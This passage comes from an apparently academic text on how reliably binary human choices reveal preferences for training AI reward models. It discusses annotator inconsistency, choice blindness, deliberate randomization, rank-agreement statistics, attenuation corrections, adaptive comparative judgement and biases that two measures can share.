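Models of the fixed rule disagree on 11–12% of pairs because each learned from only about 60 choices. Models of the same person disagree on another 7–9%, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the fixed rule has no random noise, so a person with stable utilities and noisy choices would also produce models that disagree more than models of the fixed rule do.

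People seem to agree with themselves only about six percentage points more than with strangers, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. But this comparison is also uneven. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, so they had up to ten times as much data, and less sampling error, than the models used to compare people with themselves. With equal data, the difference would probably be larger.

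### Repeated and reworded ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in data about language models, but their data were ratings on a 100-point scale, not binary choices. Someone who rates two answers 60 and 70 one day and 80 and 90 the next has changed both ratings but would pick the same answer each time. We therefore can't infer from shifts in ratings how often a binary choice would change.

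The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of answers from language models. In 683 pairs of nearly identical items, the same person had rated both items, and in 136 of those pairs (20%) the ratings were at least 15 points apart. In a robustness check that included many more pairs, the share was about 55%, so the estimate depends heavily on which items count as the same.

From the 136 pairs, the researchers kept the 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be confusion about the task and 1 to be a genuine but unsettled view. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

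The researchers selected all 44 cases because their ratings differed, so the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also classified the cases partly by content. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about them, but an annotator who clicked carelessly would have produced the same ratings.

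The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. They found three, and in 17% of the comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These changes cancelled out in some pairs but not in others. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% changed by that much, and the averages were 80 and 65. The changes in the app ratings resemble random noise. The difference between the reactor averages is a systematic error if the ratings are meant to measure how people judge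 the request itself. It fits the theory of constructed preference better than the kidney results do, though one of the reactor prompts mentions ignoring alarms, and some raters may have thought this made the request worse.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. These raters are inconsistent in a different sense, because they gave very different ratings to different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy. Ghafouri and colleagues measured this by dividing the variance of a person's ratings on each theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings.

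A higher ratio may reflect good judgment. Li and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. All else being equal, a rater who rates a question about how a school records grades differently from a request for pupils' personal details will have a higher ratio than one who gives both prompts 50. The raters with lower ratios gave ratings 13 points higher on average. They may have held firmer views or reacted to alarming topics without considering the details.

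The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the verdict changed for 17 of 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine both results. Since Li and colleagues favoured borderline prompts, removing a random half of the raters would probably have reversed some verdicts too.

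### Failing to notice a swapped choice

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly switch a person's choice and see whether the person notices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with 50 annotators, who each compared 20 pairs of answers from a language model. After some of the comparisons, annotators saw only their chosen answer on a new page and were asked to explain the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

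The annotators objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. Many explained why they preferred an answer they had originally rejected. One person had picked an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

This is strong evidence against relying on people's explanations of their choices. Hausman treats an annotator's stated reasons as evidence of her preferences, but here people readily gave reasons for preferences they had not expressed. The result fits better with the view that people construct at least their reasons when asked.

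Wu's experiment does not show that the original picks were arbitrary, because Wu did not ask about the original pairs again. The annotators might have made the same choices every time. They no longer had both answers in front of them when the choices were swapped, and they may have forgotten the details or trusted the page over their own memory. Nine of the 39 who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and some explanations of swapped choices referred to the answer the person had really picked. In ordinary annotation, the platform has already recorded the pick by the time anyone asks for a reason.

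False feedback may still affect later choices. Wu cites an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, in which the swaps influenced what people chose afterwards. If the same happens with text, an annotator's second answer might match what she believes she chose the first time. Asking her again would then measure her memory as well as her preference.

Wu also reversed some of the labels in a large set of comparisons and trained reward models on them. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. As in the toy experiment, random reversals mostly leave the order intact but shrink the utility gaps. In the first example, they would lower A's share of picks over B from 73% to about 68%, and the gap from 0.99 to 0.77. Because Wu reversed these labels artificially, the experiment doesn't measure any harm from choice blindness, but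 it suggests that developers could overlook unreliable labels if they monitor only accuracy.

### Changing an answer on purpose

Some people deliberately give different answers to the same question. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, offered 80 students choices between lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected choice. When the same question came up three times, far apart and without warning, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. The researchers then asked questions three times in a row after telling the students that they would be repeated, and 71% still changed at least one answer.

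Nearly all the changes came in questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In one, the first lottery paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens with equal probability and the second paid 19, 32, 38 or 86, so both paid an average of 43.75 tokens. Students took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and 2 seconds for each immediate repeat. They were probably not reconsidering the lotteries in that time.

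The students could sometimes pay one token to have a computer toss a coin between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who maximizes expected utility, even with a utility function that changes from one moment to the next, should never pay for this. Before the fee, the coin toss is worth

½u(A) + ½u(B),

which can't exceed the utility of the better lottery, and the fee makes it worth less.

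Two coders classified the explanations given by students who changed their answers to immediate repeats. Where the coders agreed, 79% of the students said they had changed deliberately, usually to spread their risk. Wu's experiment is a reason to be cautious about such explanations, but the coin tosses support them. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model could still explain these changes if a new disturbance arises each time. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the possible reasons for mixing options and found that stochastic choice explained most of the mixing. Preferences that favour a mixture and incomplete preferences explained only a small proportion.

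If the mixing is deliberate, a learned utility function misrepresents it. Suppose a student picks A twice and B once because she wants some of each, and prefers this mixture to three picks of A or three of B. No pair of numbers for A and B can represent that preference. The Bradley–Terry model converts her picks into a utility gap of log(2) ≈ 0.69, as though she preferred A and had picked B by mistake. A behaviourist can account for her choices by treating the whole sequence of picks as the option, much as Thoma redescribes the choice between coffee and tea. An annotator judging which of two answers is better has less reason to spread her risk, so deliberate mixing is probably rarer among annotators.

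### Letting people correct themselves

Another approach is to show people their inconsistencies and ask what they want to do about them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked participants whether they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow certain rules. These included transitivity, which forbids loops, and consistency, which requires a person who picks one lottery over another to do so every time. Participants had a reason to answer honestly, because a rule they accepted could be used to make a choice that determined their payment. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time and deliberately unappealing opposites of those rules about 10% of the time.

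Participants then chose between lotteries, and often broke rules they had accepted. The researchers showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the conflicts, gave up the rule in 13%, and left just over a third unresolved.

These results give some support to preference purification. Infante and colleagues objected that economists have no independent standard for calling a choice a mistake, but here the participants supplied the standard themselves. But as with Savage's gambles, the rules don't determine which of two conflicting choices to change. Someone who picked A on Monday and B on Tuesday can satisfy the consistency rule by changing either pick, and may not decide which until the researcher points out the conflict. The revised choice could then be another constructed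 preference.

Participants may also revise their choices because they think they should. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck guarded against this by including the opposite rules and making it as easy to give up a rule as to change a choice.

The evidence is weakest for consistency, the rule that matters most when asking people again. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on another rule, that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that people treat violations as mistakes only for that rule and for transitivity. They found no evidence of this for consistency. People may therefore want to remove a loop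 from their preferences without regarding a changed answer as an error. If an annotator picks A in one session and B in the next, a researcher can't assume that either pick was a mistake.

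## Choosing an independent ranking and measuring agreement

Learned utilities may differ from what a person prefers even when they fit the person's choices closely and the person makes the same choices a month later. To detect such a difference, a researcher needs an independent ranking, an ordering of the same options obtained without the choices used to learn the utilities.

### Where a second ranking can come from

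A researcher could get an independent ranking by asking the same people to put the whole list in order, rate each option, or say how much they would pay for each one. The researcher could also observe what they choose when the choice has real consequences, or get the ranking from other people, such as experts or members of a different population.

These rankings differ in how independent they are of the binary choices. We can grade their independence by checking whether they used the same people, the same form of question and the same information about the options.

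| Ranking | Same people? | Same form of question? | Same information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the whole list in order | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| Ratings out of 100 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prices offered | Yes | No | Yes |
| Later choices with real consequences | Yes | Often | Usually more |
| Expert marks | No | No | Usually more |
| Binary choices by another population | No | Yes | Yes |

Each "yes" marks a way the same error could get into both rankings. Suppose an annotator overlooks a false statement in one of two answers. If she rates both answers out of 100 after the same quick reading, she will probably overlook it again, while an expert who checks the facts will find it. But if she favours whichever answer comes first, rating the answers one at a time may be enough to expose the bias.

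Changing the form of the question can also change the ranking. In preference reversals, people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, and the disagreement doesn't show whether the choice or the price is wrong. Rankings of AI systems have a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how different tests rank the same models, and excludes four tests because their rankings were sensitive to format.

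The ranking must also measure the target preference. An expert's scores are highly independent of an annotator's choices, but if the target is what the annotator will pick next week, an expert who disagrees with her hasn't found an error. If the target is her judgment after careful reading, her own ratings might be a better test, if she makes them after someone has checked the facts in each answer for her. These ratings come from the same person as the choices, but she is answering a different question with different information.

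### Why held-out choices are not an independent ranking

Developers often test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. This measures how well the model predicts choices, which is what matters if the target is future choices under the same conditions. But the same people made the held-out choices, answering the same question with the same information, so any systematic error in the training data is also in the test data.

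In the earlier example, a person's true utilities for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but the person likes B's format. This person picks A over B 38% of the time, B over C 92% and A over C 88%. The fitted utilities put B first, then A, then C. This order correctly predicts 81% of new picks and the true order only 73%, so a test on held-out choices would favour the wrong order.

Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a prediction as correct if it matches the order of the true utilities, whatever the person picks. Researchers studying real people don't know the true utilities, so they have to use an independent ranking instead.

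### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Kendall's coefficient, written τ, uses the same count but runs from −1 to 1:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

If there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's coefficient. The share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes. Twenty options make 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs, so if τ is 0.8, the rankings disagree about a tenth of them, or 19 pairs.

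Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. With n options and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose the learned utilities rank five options A, B, C, D, E. One independent ranking is B, A, C, E, D, and another is C, A, B, D, E. Each reverses two of the ten pairs in the learned order, so τ is 0.6 and pairwise accuracy is 80% for both. The squared differences in rank add up to 4 for the first and 6 for the second, so Spearman's coefficient is 0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The second is lower because squaring gives extra weight to C's move of two places.

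Spearman's coefficient is usually larger than Kendall's tau when rankings agree fairly well, so it matters which one a study reports. Pairwise accuracy is the easiest to interpret, though two unrelated rankings would still score about 50%.

### Widely spaced options and the top of the list

Agreement between two rankings depends partly on which options are ranked. Suppose an expert compares each pair of five options once and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. If neighbouring options have utilities 2 apart, the expert will agree with the true order on about 95% of pairs. If they are 0.2 apart, the same expert will agree on about 60%. A researcher can therefore get a high agreement score by including a few options that everyone likes and a few that nobody likes.

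Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found an example of this in machine translation, where researchers compare automatic measures of translation quality with human ratings. For 22 systems that translated English into German, scores from one such measure, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. Without two outlying systems, the correlation was −0.01. The scores separated the two very poor systems from the rest but were no guide to the order of the other 20.

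This was an ordinary correlation between scores, which is especially sensitive to outliers. Rank correlations limit the influence of one extreme score, but they can still be high when two rankings disagree about the best options. Suppose two rankings of 20 options agree except that one reverses the top five. Only 10 of the 190 pairs are in opposite orders, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.89 and Spearman's is 0.97, yet the option that one ranking puts first is fifth in the other. For a developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, this disagreement matters more than any further down the list.

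*A General Class of Weighted Rank Correlation Measures* (2020) points out that the Spearman and Kendall coefficients don't show which parts of two rankings agree, and proposes measures that give more weight to one end. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) describes earlier work of this kind, including a version of Kendall's coefficient for only the top few items in each list. A simpler solution is to report agreement among the top options separately, and whether both rankings have the same winner.

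However, low agreement at the top of a ranking may be due to chance. For systems translating German into English, Mathur and colleagues found that the automatic measure BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings among the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 among the top four, a group that differs by only one system. They suggest that such results occur when the systems are so close in quality that their order in the human ratings is largely due to chance.

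More data will slowly improve agreement between the rankings. *STRABLE* (2026) shows that as two independent tests of equal size grow, the remaining disagreement between their rankings depends only on the pair that is hardest to tell apart. If two options differ in utility by only 0.1, it takes about 1,600 choices between them to reduce the standard error to half that difference.

### The highest accuracy a perfect utility function can reach

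If a person picks their preferred option 75% of the time, a utility function that ranks every pair correctly will predict only 75% of their picks. The other 25% go against the person's own preference. A score of 70% should therefore be compared with 75%, not with 100%. If the learned utilities have the right order for a share a of the pairs, they will predict

0.75a + 0.25(1 − a)

of the picks. Setting this equal to 0.70 gives a = 0.9, so a function that predicts 70% of picks has the right order for 90% of the pairs.

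For each pair, this ceiling is the probability of the more common pick. In the first example, those probabilities were 73%, 73% and 88%, so the average ceiling was 78%. A researcher who tests only close pairs will have a lower ceiling than one who includes many easy ones, so we can't say whether an accuracy of 65% is good without knowing how close the pairs were.

In practice, the ceiling on agreement is unknown. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that noise in human judgments prevents any automatic measure of text quality from scoring perfectly, and that the highest possible score is unclear.

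Asking people again gives a rough answer. Someone who picks the preferred option 75% of the time in every pair will give the same answer on two occasions 62.5% of the time. But someone who is certain about a quarter of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest will also repeat 62.5% of their answers, and for this person the ceiling is only 62.5%. In general, if people repeat a share r of their answers, and the two answers are independent, the ceiling lies between

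r and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2.

If a person repeats their earlier answer 62.5% of the time (r = 0.625), the best possible accuracy in predicting their choices is between 62.5% and 75%. A learned utility function can therefore predict a person's choices better than their own earlier answers do.

Researchers can raise the ceiling on agreement by testing against majority choices instead of single picks. If a person compares each pair five times and picks the preferred option 75% of the time, the majority will favour that option in about 90% of pairs.

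### Correcting for unreliability

Noise also limits the correlation between learned utilities and an independent set of scores. Reliability, in this calculation, is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the options. Charles Spearman published the relevant formula in 1904, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives it in this form:

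observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

Random errors spread out each set of scores but don't make the two sets rise and fall together, so they lower the correlation. Suppose the learned utilities have a reliability of 0.90 and an expert's marks have a reliability of 0.70. If both measured the same thing, we would still expect a correlation of only √(0.90 × 0.70), or about 0.79. If the observed correlation is 0.75, the correlation corrected for random error is 0.75/√(0.90 × 0.70), or about 0.94.

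The corrected figure estimates how well the learned utilities and the expert's marks would agree if neither contained random noise. Someone who plans to use the learned utilities as they are, noise included, should correct only for the noise in the expert's marks. This gives 0.75/√0.70 = 0.90.

For the Bradley–Terry model, researchers can calculate the reliability of the utilities from the fit:

reliability = 1 − (mean squared standard error) / (variance of the utilities).

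With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a mean squared standard error of 0.225, the reliability is 1 − 0.225/2.25 = 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, call this scale separation reliability. They also describe a more direct method: split the judges randomly into two groups, fit the model to each group's choices, and correlate the two sets of utilities. After analysing 101 sets of comparisons from various disciplines, they concluded that scale separation reliability can be used as a substitute for measuring agreement between groups of judges, but recommended a minimum of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

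Splitting the judges underestimates reliability because each half has only half the data. A common adjustment replaces the correlation r between the halves with 2r/(1 + r), which turns 0.82 into 0.90. Without this adjustment, the corrected correlation would be 0.99 instead of 0.94.

The correction can be too large for another reason. Johnson (1950) argued that reliabilities based on split halves or on two versions of a test shouldn't be used in Spearman's formula. If the two halves or versions measure slightly different things, their correlation with each other falls, but their correlations with other measures don't tend to fall, so the formula corrects for a reduction that didn't happen.

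The formula also assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. Curley and Wetcher-Hendricks note in *Correction for Attenuation of the Multiple Correlation Coefficient Given Non-Independent Error Scores* that standard corrections ignore correlated errors. If a liking for long answers affects both the choices and the ratings, it raises the observed correlation, and dividing by 0.79 raises the correlation further.

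The corrected correlation can exceed 1, as *Inference for correlations corrected for attenuation* warns, because the observed correlation and the reliabilities are all estimates. In the example, an observed correlation of 0.85 would become 1.07. Spearman's formula is for ordinary correlations between scores, so with rank correlations the result is only approximate.

*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* discusses a more basic objection from Borsboom and Mellenbergh, that calling the corrected figure a correlation between two underlying traits assumes the tests measure those traits. Here the 0.94 would describe the relation between whatever the choices and the marks consistently measure, which may not be preference. It is best to report the observed correlation first, then the corrected one and the reliabilities used to calculate it.

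### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

When there are many options, researchers often let a computer choose each new pair based on earlier results. The computer pairs options that seem close in quality, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds little information. Education researchers call this adaptive comparative judgement. Its advocates reported very high reliability from fewer comparisons than random pairing would need.

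Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that the method can substantially inflate the reliability calculated from the fit. They obtained values above 0.8 even from random data, which contain no real differences.

*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) explains why. When two strong essays of similar quality are compared, one has to win, and the model then gives it a very high score for beating a strong opponent. The luck would even out with enough comparisons, but most studies have few per essay. Adaptive pairing makes such matches more common, which stretches the scale and raises the variance in the reliability formula. With a mean squared standard error of 0.5, increasing the standard deviation of the scores from 1.5 to 4.65 raises the reliability from 0.78 to 0.98.

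Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then tested this with real examiners and 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. One group compared pairs chosen by an adaptive algorithm, and a separate group compared random pairs. Hamilton and Tawn describe the design and the spread of the scores. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) gives the reliabilities.

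| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 18 | 16 |
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 4.65 | 1.77 |
| Calculated reliability | 0.97 | 0.70 |

When Hamilton and Tawn combined all the comparisons, the standard deviation was 1.52, so the adaptive scores were about three times too spread out. The examiners from the adaptive study also compared 20 of the essays with one another in every possible pairing, and on that basis Vitello and Bramley put the reliability at 0.82 instead of 0.97. (The version of the study published in 2019 gives 0.84, and 0.72 for random pairs.)

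They also compared both sets of scores with two outside measures, the principal examiner's mark for the same essay and for a different one. The scores from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with these marks, even though their calculated reliability was much lower.

In another case, reported in Kimbell (2021), *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, two teams of judges adaptively compared the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. The calculated reliability was 0.95, but the two teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. If 0.95 had been right and the teams had judged by the same standard, the correlation should have been about 0.95 too. In two studies of mathematics work, however, separate teams' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to the calculated reliability of about 0.9, so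 adaptive pairing doesn't always cause a serious problem.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Kimbell describes a modified algorithm that avoids the closest pairs and requires at least 15 rounds of judging. Bramley agrees that this would remove the inflation, but questions whether adaptive pairing is worthwhile when random pairing takes only somewhat longer. Hamilton and Tawn instead change the fitting method by giving each essay a small fraction of an imaginary win against every other essay. In the adaptive study, one version reduced the standard deviation from 4.60 to 1.43, but it seemed to shrink the scores from random pairs too much.

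According to Kinnear and colleagues, many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing. This is sensible when testing learned utilities against another ranking, because the correction for unreliability requires a trustworthy estimate of reliability. If adaptive pairing is needed to keep the number of comparisons manageable, a researcher can estimate reliability by having two separate groups judge the same options and correlating their results.

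### Fixing the test in advance

Researchers should choose the ranking, the coefficient and the subset of options before seeing the results, because afterwards they can usually find ones that make the agreement look better. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) did this in *RehearsalBench*, which ranked AI models by how well they forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres. They registered their criteria for agreement before testing whether the same models would rank similarly on 33 real organizational changes. They also disguised the real cases and checked whether the models already knew the outcomes. The two rankings matched closely.

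For learned utilities, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Write down the target preference and choose a ranking that measures it. Among suitable rankings, prefer one that differs from the choices in people, form of question and information.
2. Choose the options before fitting any utilities. Include enough close ones to make the test informative, and name the group that matters most, such as the five options at the top of the independent ranking.
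3. Pair the options at random, vary which one comes first, and repeat some questions to estimate the ceiling.
4. Choose one main coefficient, and decide how to treat ties and careless answers and whether to correct for unreliability.
5. State which results would count as agreement, both for the whole list and for the group that matters most.
6. Name a rival explanation, such as length. The utilities should agree better with the independent ranking than with a ranking by length.
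7. Finish fitting the utilities before anyone involved in the fitting sees the independent ranking.

The threshold in step 5 should depend on the number of options. With 20 options, two unrelated rankings will rarely have a Kendall coefficient above about 0.3. With five, the coefficient will reach 0.6 by chance 12% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.8, which allows the rankings to disagree about one of the ten pairs of options, reduces this to 4%.

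## What agreement with an independent ranking shows and leaves open

A match between learned utilities and an independent ranking is a reason to trust the utilities, because two procedures with unrelated errors would rarely put the same options in the same order unless both tracked the same thing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) makes this argument for psychological tests and illustrates it with the Ames room, a distorted room that looks ordinary to one eye at a fixed point. Rooms of many shapes would produce the same image in that eye, but a second viewpoint rules out most of them.

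Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. The more two measurement methods differ, the more their agreement shows about validity and not just reliability.

### What agreement rules out

Strong agreement makes pure noise an unlikely explanation and rules out some coding mistakes. Swapping the chosen and rejected options would reverse the order of the utilities and make the rank correlation strongly negative. Attaching the utilities to the wrong options would bring the correlation near zero. If the order came only from the form of the question, it should not reappear in a second ranking that uses a different form.

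Agreement with an independent ranking is weaker evidence that the learned utilities are right if wrong utilities would often agree with it too. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the utilities are right, and expects correct utilities to reach a Kendall coefficient of at least 0.8 on five options 80% of the time. If incorrect utilities would order the options at random, they would reach 0.8 only 4% of the time. Agreement at that level is then about 19 times as likely with correct utilities as with incorrect ones, and it raises the probability that the utilities are right from 50% to 95%. But if incorrect utilities would reflect a liking for long answers that also affects the other ranking, they might reach 0.8 as often as 60% of the time, and the same result would raise the probability only to 57%.

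*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models meant to suit individual users, makes a typical argument from agreement. People and a language model scored the answers in 2,830 pairs. They favoured the same answer in 97.5% of the pairs and opposite answers in only nine, and the paper concludes that this validates the model as a judge. The result shows that the model was not scoring at random. But the people gave the better answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12, so there can have been few close pairs. The people and the model also both used rubrics listing what a particular user wants, so anything missing from a rubric was probably missing from both sets of scores.

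### How a shared bias raises agreement

Suppose the learned utility and the independent score of each option are made up as follows:

learned utility = true value + bias + noise,
independent score = true value + the same bias + different noise.

The true value is whatever the target preference would assign. Across the options, it has a variance of 1, the bias has a variance of 3 and each noise term has a variance of 0.5, and all of these are unrelated to one another. Each measure then has a variance of 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. The two measures have the true value and the bias in common, so their covariance is 1 + 3 = 4. This gives

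correlation between the measures = 4/4.5 = 0.89,
correlation of each with the true value = 1/√4.5 = 0.47.

If all the components follow bell curves, the two rankings agree on 85% of pairs, but each has the true order for only 66%.

The table shows what happens if we keep the same variances but change which measures are biased.

| Bias | Correlation between the measures | Learned utility with true value | Independent score with true value |
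|---|---|---|---|
| The same bias in both | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| No bias in either | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Bias in the independent score only | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| A separate bias in each | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Removing the shared bias lowers the agreement from 0.89 to 0.67 but makes both measures much more accurate. A researcher who compared two ways of collecting choices and kept the one whose utilities agreed better with the ranking could therefore keep the less accurate one.

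The usual remedies for noise do not remove this bias. Repeating either measurement would reproduce it, so the reliability of each measure is also 0.89. Spearman's correction for unreliability then gives a correlation of 0.89/√(0.89 × 0.89) = 1, even though the true value accounts for only 22% of the variance in each measure. Averaging a hundred measures with the same bias would raise the correlation with the true value from 0.47 to just 0.50.

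A researcher who knows only that two similar measures correlate at 0.89 can conclude little about their accuracy. If the measures shared no bias, each would correlate with the true value at √0.89 ≈ 0.94. If shared bias accounted for all of their agreement, their correlation with the true value would be zero.

### Biases that two measures can share

Xing notes that people with little time attend to features that are quick to check, such as length, fluency, format and a confident tone. Those features are just as easy to see when someone rates an answer as when they choose between two. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing language models, adds that the opening words of an answer can have too much influence and that faster answers may seem more reliable. It also says the effect of style is hard to separate from genuine preference.

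Another possible shared bias is familiarity. According to research reviewed in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), human preference data favour familiar text, and language models acting as judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A second ranking from a language model may therefore not be very independent.

Rankings from different companies' models may not be independent, because models with the same taste will agree with each other whether or not people share that taste. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed results on whether language models favour text written by language models. It found a large preference that the models shared and no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. The data came from only one pair of companies and could not exclude the own-model effects of 3 to 12 percentage points that other studies report.

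*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used language models to judge 2,500 responses, but treated human ratings of 300 of them as the main evidence because the models might have related biases. It also barred models from judging responses by models from the same company. That rule guards against models favouring responses from their own company's models, but not against a preference that all the judges share.

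Missing information, such as a false statement that nobody checks, has the same effect as a shared taste.

Measures can also lose their independence when one group of raters sees another's ratings. Campbell and Fiske discuss an assessment in which staff, teammates and the people being assessed rated the same 22 traits. The staff and the teammates agreed most, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own.

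Whether a shared influence is a bias depends on what one is trying to measure, as with the hurried annotator's liking for long answers. Campbell and Fiske point out that a habit of agreeing with every statement, which spoils one psychologist's questionnaire, is what another psychologist wants to measure.

### Comparing the utilities with a ranking of something else

If a bias toward length produced the agreement, the utilities should also agree with a ranking by word count. Suppose the bias in the example comes entirely from length. Each measure then correlates with word count at √(3/4.5) = 0.82. The researcher can measure this correlation by counting words, but can't observe the correlation of 0.47 with the true value.

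The researcher can also calculate how much agreement remains after removing the effect of length from both measures. This is the partial correlation. Here, where both measures have the same correlation with word count, it is

(0.889 − 0.667)/(1 − 0.667) = 0.67,

where 0.667 is the square of the correlation with word count. So the two measures do have something in common besides length. In this example it is the true value, and subtracting the effect of length from the utilities would raise their correlation with it from 0.47 to 0.82.

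The subtraction works because length and true value are unrelated in the example. If longer answers are better, perhaps because they are more complete, correct utilities will also correlate with word count, and subtracting length will remove some of the true value. A researcher can reduce this problem by including good short answers and bad long ones in the test.

Campbell and Fiske recommend a more general version of this check, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and calculates all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should correlate clearly, and more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

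One of their examples comes from a study of attitudes towards fathers, bosses and peers. The researchers measured each attitude in 57 people with an interview and with a checklist of descriptive traits. The table shows the correlations between the two methods.

| | Checklist: father | Checklist: boss | Checklist: peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: father | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Interview: boss | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
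| Interview: peers | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.23 |

In the interviews, attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64. This is less convincing evidence for a general attitude to authority than it looks, because the interview and checklist measures of attitude to bosses correlated at −0.10, so they cannot both have measured it well. Only the attitude to fathers clearly passes the comparison with other traits. The checklists had low reliability coefficients, between 0.24 and 0.55, which would have lowered all the correlations in the table.

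A measure can also fail because it agrees too well with a measure of a different trait. In 1936, the psychologist Robert Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence alongside a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske rearranged six of the subtests to compare the two traits. The social intelligence subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with mental alertness subtests of a different type at 0.29 to 0.40, so there was no sign that they measured a separate ability.

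A researcher could have annotators judge the helpfulness and politeness of the same answers, once by binary choice and once by rating. If the helpfulness utilities learned from the choices agreed better with the politeness utilities than with the helpfulness ratings, the annotators would probably be expressing a general impression of each answer. Psychologists call this a halo effect. In an early example, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63.

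The check covers only the alternatives that the researcher thinks to measure. Utilities that pass a comparison with length and politeness might still reflect a confident tone. Campbell and Fiske consider this unavoidable, because nobody can show that a measure differs from every other trait. They suggest that in practice a researcher can at most find evidence that two measures have more in common than their shared method explains.

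### What disagreement can mean

Low agreement does not show that the learned utilities are wrong. In the third row of the table of biases, accurate utilities correlate at only 0.38 with a biased ranking. The correlation is also 0.38 when the utilities are biased and the ranking is accurate. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for two measures that fail to agree: neither measures the trait, only one of them does, or there is no single trait to measure.

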